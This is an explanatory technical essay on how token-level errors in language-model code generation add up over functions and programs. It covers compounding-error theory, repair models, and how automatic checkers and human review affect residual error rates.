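# Error rates in code written by language models: from single tokens to working programs

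## How a model writes code, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and program code to predict how a text continues. People use these models to write functions from plain English descriptions, to find and repair faults, and to build whole programs. The models write in small units called tokens, and they seldom get any single token wrong. But a program is long and one wrong symbol can be enough to break it, so a model with a low error rate per token can still have a high error rate per program. How low the error rate per token has to be, and whether an automatic check could replace a person who reads the code, depend first on what counts as an error. "Token accuracy" can mean at least three different quantities, and confusing them can throw an estimate off by several orders of magnitude.

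### Tokens and sampling

A token is a short string of characters, often a word, part of a word or a symbol, from a fixed list known as the vocabulary. In the formal definition that *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) uses, a language model is a function that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate code, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and calls the function again, until a special token marks the end. The probability of a whole program is then a product:

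P(program | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and higher values flatten the distribution. Suppose the model gives `<=` a probability of 0.9 and `<` a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding produces `<=` every time, while sampling at temperature 1 produces `<` in about one run out of ten. The same prompt can therefore lead to many programs. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) explains that sampling tokens, parsing them and running the resulting program gives a distribution over programs and over their results. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, but whether a program is correct depends on its results.

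When a model generates code, each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own mistakes. During training, the model instead predicts each token from the true text up to that point, which researchers call teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) describes this difference. A mistake during generation can therefore put the model in a situation that its training did not cover, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a cascade of further mistakes may follow.

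### A function with one wrong sign

Take this instruction: return the running total after each element of a list. Such a statement of what the code must do, formal or informal, is its specification. A model might answer with ten lines of Python:

```python
def running_totals(values):
    totals = []
    total = 0
    i = 0
    last = len(values) - 1
    while i < last:
        total = total + values[i]
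        totals.append(total)
        i = i + 1
    return totals
```

The sixth line should have `<=` where it has `<`. Given the list `[3, 5, 2]`, the function runs without a crash or a warning but returns `[3, 8]` instead of `[3, 8, 10]`.

The function has 50 tokens, counting each name, keyword, number, operator and bracket as one and ignoring layout. (Real tokenizers split some long names and merge some brackets, so their counts would differ a little.) Of the 50 tokens, 49 (98%) match the corrected version. But functional correctness, meaning that the program does what its specification requires when it runs, is all or nothing, so the function counts as wrong.

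Whether `<` is correct depends on the rest of the code. If the fifth line had been `last = len(values)`, `<` would have been correct and `<=` would have caused a crash. Most of the other tokens left the model little choice, since an opening bracket follows `len` and a colon follows the loop condition. The comparison sign can be called a key token because it determines how the program behaves.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this property of code "token fragility", and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*. They took correct solutions to short Python tasks and swapped one operator, name or number for another of the same kind. The altered functions failed their tests 90.1% of the time when the replacement was random, and 86.3% of the time when it was likely at that spot according to a small language model. The failing functions had bodies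 of about 56 tokens on average, close to the size of the example above. These rates apply to tokens that affect what the code does, not to the average token, and some of the swaps that passed may have introduced errors that the tests missed.

Small faults of this kind can also be fixed with small edits. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) planted faults in 400 working functions, with 43.0% of the faults in comparisons, edge-case guards and Boolean constants. In half of the functions, a single-token edit restores the original.

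But both experiments start from correct code, so their faults are tidier than real ones. Zhang and colleagues also collected 940 incorrect programs that a very small model (half a billion parameters) had written on its own. Only four of these were within four token edits of the reference solution. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming tasks, the median distance was 109 edits, in functions whose bodies averaged 113 tokens. Part of that distance doesn't reflect errors, since a failing program may be close to some other correct solution. Still, a weak model's typical failure looks more like a wrong approach than like a correct program with one wrong token. A stronger model's failures may well be closer to working code, but this experiment didn't test one.

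### Three quantities called token accuracy

The 98% above is reference agreement, the share of tokens that match a given text. Training software routinely reports it. For example, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a tool for adapting models to new data, logs `mean_token_accuracy`, the proportion of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the training text. This is a sensible measure of imitation, but it greatly overstates errors in code because most tasks have many correct programs. The running-totals function could use a `for` loop, name its counter `k`, or call `itertools.accumulate` from Python's standard library in a single line. Each of these versions would differ from the reference repeatedly and still be correct.

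*Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, by Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026), shows how far off the measure can be. The researchers studied models that reconstruct C source code from compiled programs. They gave a model the true preceding tokens and checked its top prediction for the next one. In one set-up, on a version of HumanEval, the prediction matched the original source at 80.9% of positions. If every mismatch broke the program, and mismatches were independent, a 50-token function would be correct about once in 40,000 attempts. In fact, a candidate picked at random from those that compiled passed all its tests for about 68% of the inputs, and the candidate with the highest average likelihood did so for 73.3%. (These shares leave out the few inputs for which no candidate compiled.) Across the four set-ups, matches were rarest for keywords and names. Compilation discards variable names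 and qualifiers such as `const`, so the model has to guess them, but a program runs the same whatever its variables are called.

A faulty program can also agree with its reference more closely than a correct one does. The faulty function above agrees with its reference almost perfectly, while the correct one-liner hardly agrees at all. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, reports that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores, which measure textual overlap with a reference, than correct ones.

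Token confidence is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote, usually averaged over the program, and it can be calculated without a reference. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, recorded it for four open models. On a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, one of them, CodeLlama, averaged 0.962 in programs that passed and 0.956 in programs that failed. A model may spread its probability over several good continuations or put nearly all of it on a bad one, so an average of 0.956 does not mean that 4.4% of the tokens are wrong.

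A compounding argument needs the per-token error rate, which is the chance that the next token leaves no correct program reachable without a later repair. The idea comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued that models that generate one token at a time must fail on long outputs. The notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* quotes his definition of this rate, e, as the probability that a token "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". The tree has a branch for every correct program, so it can include both a version with a `for` loop and one with a `while` loop. The argument also requires the error to be unrecoverable, as Miranda (2026) states in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*.

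Of the three quantities, only the chance of staying in the tree, multiplied across all tokens, gives the chance that the whole program is correct, which is what the compounding formula (1 − e)ⁿ is meant to calculate. Multiplying reference agreement across tokens estimates the chance of reproducing one particular text. Multiplying the token confidences gives the chance that the model would write the identical program if it sampled again from the same distribution. For 50 tokens with an average confidence of 0.956, that chance is at most 11%, whether or not the program works.

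### Finding the token that went wrong

The per-token error rate is the right quantity, but it is awkward to measure. When the model has written `while i <` in the faulty function, the line can still continue `last + 1:` and be correct. Strictly, the error occurs at the colon after `last`, which rules out adding `+ 1`. Even then, extra code after the loop could add the missing element, so the definition has to exclude later repairs.

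Comparing a faulty program with a repaired one does not always show which tokens are wrong either. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) labelled tokens as incorrect if they did not match the repair. It had to exclude white space, line breaks and comments, which can change without affecting behaviour. When a repair only inserted new code, every old token still matched, so the paper flagged the nearest line. It eventually labelled whole lines instead of tokens, which was somewhat less precise.

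Another approach is to estimate how the probability of a correct result changes within a text, by having the model complete the text many times from a given point and counting how often the result is correct. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for "pivotal" tokens, at which this probability changes sharply. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability at each token, using 64 completions per position, for seven small models on mathematics problems, and found that single tokens could make it collapse. When Llama-3.1-8B had got a grade-school problem wrong after such a drop, restarting just before the first token that caused one gave a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when that token was kept. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of the tokens that caused these drops were the ones the model had rated most probable,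 so unlucky sampling explains only some of them.

In the same data, a token that sharply lowers the chance of success is not always a mistake in itself, and the model can recover from it. In one solution the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the arithmetic did not go wrong at either. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself, and the probability rose to 0.80. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such drop, 32.4% still ended in the correct answer. These are solutions to mathematics problems, not code, and the probability of success can fall by any amount, whereas LeCun's e counts a token as either wrong or not. Still, this is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of e, and it suggests that many errors can be recovered from.

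### Checkers and pass rates

Researchers usually ignore a finished program's tokens and apply a checker, which is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects code. Compilers, test suites and proof checkers are all examples. Most published results use test suites, and the most common measure is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single attempt passes the tests. With k attempts per task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of them passes. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) is typical of current practice in using pass@k as its main measure and similarity to a reference as a secondary one.

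A faulty program can pass its tests. Suppose `running_totals` has two tests, one that uses an empty list and one that checks that the first total for `[3, 5, 2]` is 3. The faulty function passes both and counts towards pass@1 as if it were correct. The residual error rate is the share of accepted programs that are still wrong. If a checker accepts 80 programs out of 100 and four of those 80 are faulty, pass@1 is 80% and the residual error rate is 5%. The 20 rejected programs waste time, but the checker has caught them, while the four faulty programs it accepted go into use.

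### One pass, drafts and agents

Everything so far assumes that the model writes the program in one pass, from the first token to the last. The model cannot go back and change a token, for example from `<` to `<=`, but it can add code further down to compensate.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an error in the reasoning does no harm if the model corrects it before the final answer. A commenter on the forum essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* argued, in reply to LeCun, that a model can start with a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

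Some systems try to correct errors while the program is still being written. In *SemGuard* (2025), a separate evaluator scores the unfinished program after each new line, starting with the second. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the system goes back to the start of the line, makes the line's first token less likely and samples again. Diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a whole text at once instead of writing from left to right, can in principle replace a wrong token in place. In one round of revision, the three that Zhang and colleagues tested repaired between 14% and 78% of programs with a single wrong token.

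An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software that runs the code, returns the output or the error message to the model and lets it edit the file. *Dr. Boot* (2025) notes that this takes several model calls, each dependent on the one before. The agent can change tokens it has already written, so the version that matters is the one it hands over at the end. An agent that runs `running_totals([3, 5, 2])` gets back `[3, 8]` and has a good opportunity to correct the sign. If it tests only the empty list, it gets back the right answer, an empty list, and the error stays.

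## Theory: how small token errors add up over a function and a program

The simplest theory of how token errors add up is the compounding formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the per-token error rate and n is the number of tokens. It treats the first wrong token as ruining the program, with no chance for later tokens to repair it. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the formula describes real code depends on three assumptions, which fail to different degrees.

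### The compounding formula

Let e₁ be the chance that the first token leaves no correct program reachable. Let e₂ be that chance for the second token, given that the first was fine, and so on up to eₙ. Without repairs, a program works only if the model gets past every token, so

P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

So far we have assumed only that nothing repairs an error. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ also assumes that the error rate is the same at every position and that errors are independent of each other. Miranda lists the same three assumptions. Independence, the least obvious of them, means that a program whose first 79 tokens are correct is no more likely than any other to get token 80 right.

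For small e, the result depends almost entirely on e × n, the expected number of errors:

| Per-token error rate | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Miranda also expresses the decay as a half-life. At a per-token error rate of 1%, the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% it halves about every 700.

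The formula also gives e from a pass rate. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks that need a 200-token function. Then (1 − e)²⁰⁰ = 0.9, and e is about 0.0005, or one fatal token in 1,900. On this theory, a model with the same error rate would write a working 10,000-token program only 0.5% of the time. To reach 90% at that length, e would have to be fifty times lower, or about one in 95,000.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

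Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put the formula under the claim that such models "are doomed" and concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His redesign would first search for a good answer in an abstract form and then turn it into text, as he explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Code wasn't his main target, and the same slides list "code writing assistance" among the things these models are good for.

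LeCun has acknowledged one of the assumptions, that errors are independent. He called it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, and *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide while keeping the conclusion. When Fridman asked whether the training text might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun answered that fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too varied to cover. The variety of those prompts is a reason to expect a high e on unfamiliar tasks, but not to expect errors to compound.

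Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on program length, because a tenfold lower e allows a program ten times as long at the same success rate. The "not fixable" claim therefore also assumes that e cannot keep falling, and nothing in the formula supports that assumption.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is closer to the case of code. In it, LeCun points out that with programs and proofs "you can run and check them", so a system can rate its own output during training. He also describes systems that generate many candidates and pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". By that standard, a coding agent that runs its own tests is arguably not a pure language model, and the argument that token errors add up applies to the bare generator inside it.

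### Exposure bias

A constant e may also be too optimistic because of exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing and generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analysed this mismatch with a result from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn to act by copying an expert. If a model's average error per step is ε on the expert's text, its total error over T steps of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The total is at the lower end if errors don't lead to further errors, and at the upper end if the error per step keeps growing.

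Arora and colleagues then had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. It exceeded the minimum Tε by 61% with greedy decoding and by 39% with sampling at temperature 1. "Error" here means the gap between the model's probabilities and those of a reference model, so these figures do not measure how often generated text or programs are wrong.

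*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses the same idea as a recurrence. The chance of failure at step t is q, the rate without earlier errors, plus a constant c times the sum of all earlier failure chances, which equals q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With c = 0.001, the rate would grow 2.7-fold over 1,000 steps. The paper presents this as a qualitative model and does not fit q or c to data.

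Much of this feedback does not affect functional correctness, because once a program has left the tree of correct answers, further errors leave it just as incorrect. Exposure bias can still make a correct program less likely in two ways. An unusual but correct opening may differ from the model's training data and raise e for the tokens that follow, and a broken passage may make a later repair less likely.

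Training on next-token prediction doesn't have to produce errors that grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier theorem about the ideal case, in which some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the source of the training text exactly. In that case, the gap between the model's whole outputs and the source's shrinks as the number of training sequences grows, and it doesn't depend on their length. The theorem covers any score of the whole output, including whether code is correct. A model trained this way would write working code almost as often as the source does, though human code doesn't always work.

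If no setting of the parameters fits the source, the guarantee no longer holds. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error can then grow in proportion to length, even when a good setting exists, and that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has this weakness in the worst case. How errors grow in code therefore depends heavily on how well large models can represent the process that produces good code, which the theory doesn't establish. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the error growth seen in practice may come from architecture, data or optimisation "rather than fundamental limits of next-token prediction".

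A model can also fail on long outputs without small errors adding up. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* describes a small planning task on which teacher forcing let models fit the training data by using a shortcut. Models with two different architectures then failed the task completely when they had to generate answers themselves. The failure came from what they had learned in training, so shortening the answers wouldn't have fixed it.

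### Key tokens and other tokens

The most direct reply to LeCun concerns the constant rate. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, which nearby text largely determines. With one error rate for each group,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Having two error rates changes little by itself. If key tokens always make up 9% of a program, the formula is still exponential in n, with a different average rate. The reply also depends on the claims that k grows more slowly than n and that e_non falls towards zero as context accumulates. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish three cases. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the decay is a "stretched" exponential, which is slower than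 an ordinary one. If k stops growing at some maximum, the chance of success stops falling too.

To see how much depends on the choice, take the 200-token function with a 90% pass rate again. Let 18 of its tokens (9%) be key tokens and suppose the others are never wrong, so that e_key is about 0.6%. Then extend the program to 10,000 tokens:

| How key tokens grow | Key tokens at 10,000 | Chance that the program works |
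|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.5% |
| With the square root of length | 127 | 47% |
| With the logarithm of length | 31 | 83% |
| Not at all beyond 18 | 18 | 90% |

All four rows agree for the short function, so a benchmark of short functions cannot distinguish them. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that they have not measured the quantities in their model together on any one benchmark, and describe the three cases as "arguments from supporting evidence rather than fitted curves".

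The supporting evidence is also only indirectly about code. The 9% comes from a study of natural-language text. For the case where k stops growing, the main evidence is a method that compressed a model's context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% accuracy. That result shows how little of a text a model needs to read, but it doesn't show how many decisions the model has to make when it writes.

In code, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that the number of key tokens grows in proportion to program length. A program twice as long usually has about twice as many functions, each with its own comparisons and edge cases. Repetitive code, such as a long list of similar settings, may be an exception. Non-key tokens matter too, unless their error rate falls towards zero. At a constant rate of one error in 100,000 tokens, errors in the longest program's 9,100 non-key tokens would break it about 9%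 of the time.

### Repair

Dropping the no-repair assumption changes the result far more. Suppose that a program is always in one of two states, working or broken. At each step, a is the chance that a working program breaks and r is the chance that a broken one recovers. If the program works with probability x now, then after the next step the probability is

x(1 − a) + (1 − x)r

The chance x that the program works stops changing when breaks and repairs balance, that is, when xa = (1 − x)r. In the long run, x is therefore r/(a + r), which does not depend on n.

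With a fault rate of a = 0.0005 and no repair, a program of 10,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance of working. With a repair rate of r = 0.0045, a fault lasts about 220 steps on average, and the chance settles at 90% within about a thousand steps and doesn't fall further as the program gets longer. With r = 0.05, it settles at 99%, because the long-run chance depends on the repair rate relative to the fault rate.

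Miranda proposes a two-state model of this kind as the alternative to (1 − e)ⁿ. He suggests fitting both to data on how success varies with length, for systems in which a strict checker lets the language model go back and try again. He reports no results from this test.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the same mathematics on rounds of self-correction instead of tokens. In each round they showed a model its last answer and asked the question again. Suppose the model keeps a correct answer 95% of the time (a = 0.05) and corrects a wrong one 20% of the time (r = 0.20). Its accuracy then approaches 80% from any starting point, rising if it started at 60% and falling if it started at 90%.

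The researchers estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. Across eight models and eight sets of tasks, including HumanEval, the predictions stayed close to the measured accuracy over five rounds. When the researchers changed the starting accuracy, the models still ended up at the same level. With a perfect checker, the model never spoils a correct answer, so a is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and except in the perfect-checker case they had no outside feedback, such as an error message.

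How well the two-state model fits code depends on how the code is written. When a language model writes a program in one pass, the chance of repair, r, is close to zero, because the language model can only compensate for an error in later code. r can be much higher when it revises drafts or works as an agent. The two-state model also has only one broken state, so a single repair fixes everything, whereas a real program can have several faults at once.

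### Easy and hard tasks

Averaging success rates over many tasks can suggest recovery from errors even when none occurs. Suppose that half of all tasks have a per-token error rate of 0.0001 and the other half a rate of 0.01, and that every program follows (1 − e)ⁿ exactly. At 100 tokens, the easy tasks succeed 99% of the time and the hard ones 37%, for an average of 68%. At 1,000 tokens, the easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and the hard ones almost never, for an average of 45%.

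Fitting a single error rate to the 68% success at 100 tokens gives a prediction of 2% at 1,000 tokens, but the real figure is more than twenty times higher. The apparent error rate drops from 0.39% per token over the first 100 tokens to about 0.045% over the next 900, even though the rate on each task stays the same. It drops because most programs for hard tasks have already failed, and nearly all the surviving programs are for easy ones.

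When token error rates differ between tasks, errors that are independent within each task are not independent across the whole set, because a program with no errors in its first 500 tokens is probably an easy one. These differences always make the average success rate higher than the success rate calculated from the average token error rate. Differences between tokens within a single program hardly matter, because its chance of being correct depends almost entirely on the sum of their error rates.

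Mixing easy and hard tasks also weakens the test that Miranda proposes, because the mixture produces a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, as does a model with repair. If the two-state model fitted an average curve better than (1 − e)ⁿ, that alone wouldn't show that anything had been repaired. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same task many times at several lengths, or watch individual programs break and recover. The mixture also makes the pass rate on short tasks a poor basis for predicting the pass rate on long ones, and in this example the naive prediction is much too pessimistic.

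### Errors from noise in attention

The constant rate can also be wrong in the other direction. *A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. To choose a token, the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and picks the token whose own vector is closest. The paper treats the real network as a slightly inaccurate copy of an ideal network that never errs on the task. The two networks' vectors then differ by a small error, and the real network picks a wrong token once that error exceeds a threshold.

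Each earlier token adds a little to this error. In repetitive tasks the tokens resemble each other, so their contributions tend to point the same way, and the typical size of the error grows in proportion to the length n. The researchers assume that the largest error in an output follows a bell curve in each of q directions, where q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The chance that it stays below the threshold is

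accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2sn²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here s is a noise rate, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. With q = 2 the expression simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(sn²)). The table compares this formula, for s = 0.0001, with a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100:

| Length | Attention noise | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
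| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy stays near 100% at first, then falls steeply, and then falls more slowly, as a power of the length. Extrapolating at a constant rate from measurements up to length 50 would greatly overestimate accuracy at length 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with three reasoning models from 2025 and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while (1 − e)ⁿ fitted poorly. Some results deviated systematically from the formula, and in one case it failed completely until the researchers modified the problem. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks levels off and then drops suddenly. The physical explanation for the formula is less certain than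 its fit, because a version in which the contributions to the error don't line up fitted about as well. The researchers preferred their version because its values of q were easier to interpret.

The theory covers outputs in which the model repeats one simple step on tokens from a small set, such as digits. Writing code is a different kind of task because a program contains many different decisions. Writing a program also lets the model avoid repetition. For example, the Python code that reverses a list is equally short for ten elements and for ten thousand. Raju and Netrapalli remark that models can easily write code to solve their test problems. Errors at different positions in code probably still share a cause, as they do in the theory, so independence fails within a single output as well as between tasks.

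### A ceiling set by missing context

All of these formulas take for granted that the prompt settles what the program should do. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, drops that assumption. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the user wants. The reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the wanted output, measured in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. The ceiling holds for a model of any size, because a model works from the prompt alone and computation can't add information about the user's wishes that the prompt lacks.

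Majumdar splits the gap between the ceiling and 100% into two parts. The resolvable part comes from information that exists but isn't in the prompt, such as the rest of the codebase or what the user meant by a vague word. The subjective part comes from questions with no fixed answer, as in creative writing. For code with a complete specification, the ceiling is 100%, provided that programs with the same behaviour count as the same output. An ambiguous specification leaves a resolvable gap, which clarification can close.

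Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts orders by date but doesn't say whether the newest or oldest should come first. If users want each version equally often, a model with e = 0 still writes the wrong function half the time. R* differs from the pass rate because it is a share of information. If the request narrows eight equally likely behaviours down to these two, it removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so R* is 67%, while the best possible pass rate is 50%.

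Majumdar also derives an exponential decay with length, by assuming that the chance of an unacceptable token never falls below some fixed positive value and that later tokens never undo an error, which is the no-repair assumption again. The first assumption is the premise missing from LeCun's argument, but Majumdar doesn't show that it holds for any real model.

According to Majumdar, code withstands errors better than poetry because each token in code depends mainly on its near neighbours, so an error disturbs few later tokens. The formal result for code is weaker, because it only rules out a decay faster than exponential, which Majumdar notes is impossible anyway for this kind of decay. The supporting measurements cover stretches of 32 tokens, too short to show a call to a function defined hundreds of tokens earlier. Even an error that disturbs no other token can make a function fail, as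 the wrong sign in `running_totals` did.

### From functions to programs

The same multiplication applies to the functions in a program. If a program needs 50 functions and each is correct 98% of the time, all 50 are correct 0.98⁵⁰ of the time, or 36%. For a 90% chance of a working program, each function would have to be correct 99.8% of the time. This version of the formula is more practical because researchers can measure a function's pass rate far more easily than the per-token error rate e.

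Independence is doubtful here too. For the same average accuracy per function, differences between programs raise the share that work. If half of all 50-function programs are easy, with every function correct, and the other half are hard, with each function correct 96% of the time, the average is still 98% per function, but 56% of programs work. Differences within a program lower that share. If 49 functions are each correct 99% of the time and one difficult function is correct 49% of the time, the average is again 98%, but the program works only 30% of the time.

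Correct functions also have to fit together. One function may return a price in cents while another expects euros, even though each meets its own specification. If there are 49 such connections and each is right 99% of the time, the 36% falls to 22%. But some faults do no harm in a particular program. The faulty `running_totals` leaves out the last total, which makes no difference to a caller that reads only the first one.

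Two of the three assumptions, a constant error rate and independence, fail for code. This changes the shape of the curve, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but longer programs still generally contain more decisions that affect the result, and every one of them has to be right in the end. The third assumption, that errors are not repaired, is close to true for a program written in one pass, so the product of (1 − e₁), (1 − e₂) and so on, with unequal rates, is still a sound description in that case.

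The no-repair assumption fails for drafts and agents, and reliability can stop falling with length only when errors are repaired. Larger programs also need more thorough repair. If repair brings each of 50 functions to 99% reliability and no further, and their remaining faults are independent, the whole program works 61% of the time. To do better, an agent has to find the remaining faults, which for code usually requires a checker.

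## Theory: why an automatic check decides whether people can be left out

Besides guiding repairs, a checker sorts finished code into programs to use and programs to throw away. This sorting can make a moderately reliable model good enough for a large program. The quality of the accepted code depends on the model and on how often the checker accepts incorrect programs or rejects correct ones.

### The error rate after a check

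Suppose a model drafts a function and a checker accepts or rejects it. Let q be the chance that the draft is correct. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong programs that the checker lets through, and the false rejection rate, b, is the share of correct programs that it turns away. (The letters a and r had other meanings in the two-state model of repair. From here on, r is the residual error rate.)

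Take 1,000 drafts, with q = 0.9, a = 0.05 and b = 0.02. Of the 900 correct drafts, the checker accepts 882. Of the 100 wrong ones, it accepts five. That makes 887 accepted functions, five of them wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to 0.56%. In general,

r = (1 − q)a / ((1 − q)a + q(1 − b))

The gain is much larger for a whole program. This table assumes a program of 50 functions that fit together and whose faults are independent:

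| Checker | Residual error rate per function | All 50 functions work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% |
| a = 0.05 | 0.56% | 75% |
| a = 0.001 | 0.011% | 99% |

To match the last row without a checker, the model could get only about one function in 8,800 wrong.

Cutting the model's error rate tenfold lowers r about as much as cutting the checker's false acceptance rate, a, tenfold. But for some kinds of code, people can build a checker with a false acceptance rate very close to zero, and nobody knows how to train a model with an error rate that low.

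False rejections affect r much less. If the checker rejected half of all correct drafts, the residual error rate would rise only to 1.1%, although the model would need about twice as many drafts. This matters when a language model does the checking, because *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that such reviewers often reject correct code.

A false rejection can still do damage if someone acts on it. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes how Vendetect, the security firm's tool for detecting copied code, crashed for one user, who asked the model Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but also left the tool with no output. The original function had been fine, and the crash was caused by two files in the user's repository whose names differed only in capitalisation. A check that only looked for crashes would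 have rejected the working version and accepted the broken one, but the unit tests caught the fault.

### Retries instead of reliability

With a perfect checker, a and b are both zero, so r is zero for any model that sometimes succeeds. The model's error rate then affects only the number of drafts, which averages 1/q if the drafts are independent. A model that is right 90% of the time needs an average of 1.1 drafts per function and one that is right 1% of the time needs 100, but both end up with correct code. Kleppmann (2025) applies this reasoning to formal proofs in *Prediction*. He argues that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force the model to try again.

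The number of retries needed depends on what the checker can test separately. If 50 functions are each right 90% of the time, checking them one by one takes about 56 function drafts. If the checker can only test the finished program, the model has to write about 194 complete programs, or 9,700 functions, to get one that works. Checking small parts stops errors from compounding because the model never builds on a wrong part. Miranda suggests that if models with a checker do recover from errors, the useful comparison is between generation with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive models and some other design.

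Without a checker, 100 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong and nobody knows which. Writing new drafts doesn't help if nobody can tell whether they are better than the old ones. A person who reads 500 functions chosen at random will come across only about half of the wrong ones, so someone has to read all 1,000 to find every wrong one. That can cancel out the savings from automation. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code and verifying that it works takes as long as writing it.

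### When a human review costs more than it saves

Even an imperfect checker can make human review unnecessary if the remaining errors are rare or cheap enough. Let h be the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through and R the cost of reviewing one function. A review finds an error with probability h × r and then saves L, so its expected benefit is h × r × L. Dropping the review saves money when

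h × r × L < R

Suppose a faulty function causes a loss of $10,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. With no checker, the expected benefit of a review is $600. If a checker lets through 5% of wrong programs (a = 0.05), the benefit falls to 0.6 × 0.0056 × $10,000, or about $34, which still exceeds the cost of the review. With a = 0.001, the benefit is only $0.68, so the review is no longer worth its cost. The break-even point is a residual error rate of 0.33%, which corresponds to a checker that lets through about 3% of wrong programs.

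The 60% comes from *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001), which reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. Over that range, the benefit of a review at a = 0.05 runs from $17 to $52. A poor reviewer therefore strengthens the case for full automation, even though the code is no safer. The figures also describe defects in human code, not specifically those left after a test suite has removed the obvious faults. The remaining defects may be harder to spot, though Boehm and Basili also note that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different kinds of defects.

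The condition only compares using reviewed code to using unreviewed code. At a = 0.05, an unreviewed function has an expected loss of $56, while a reviewed one costs about $43, counting the review and the errors it misses. A function worth $30 to its users isn't worth deploying either way.

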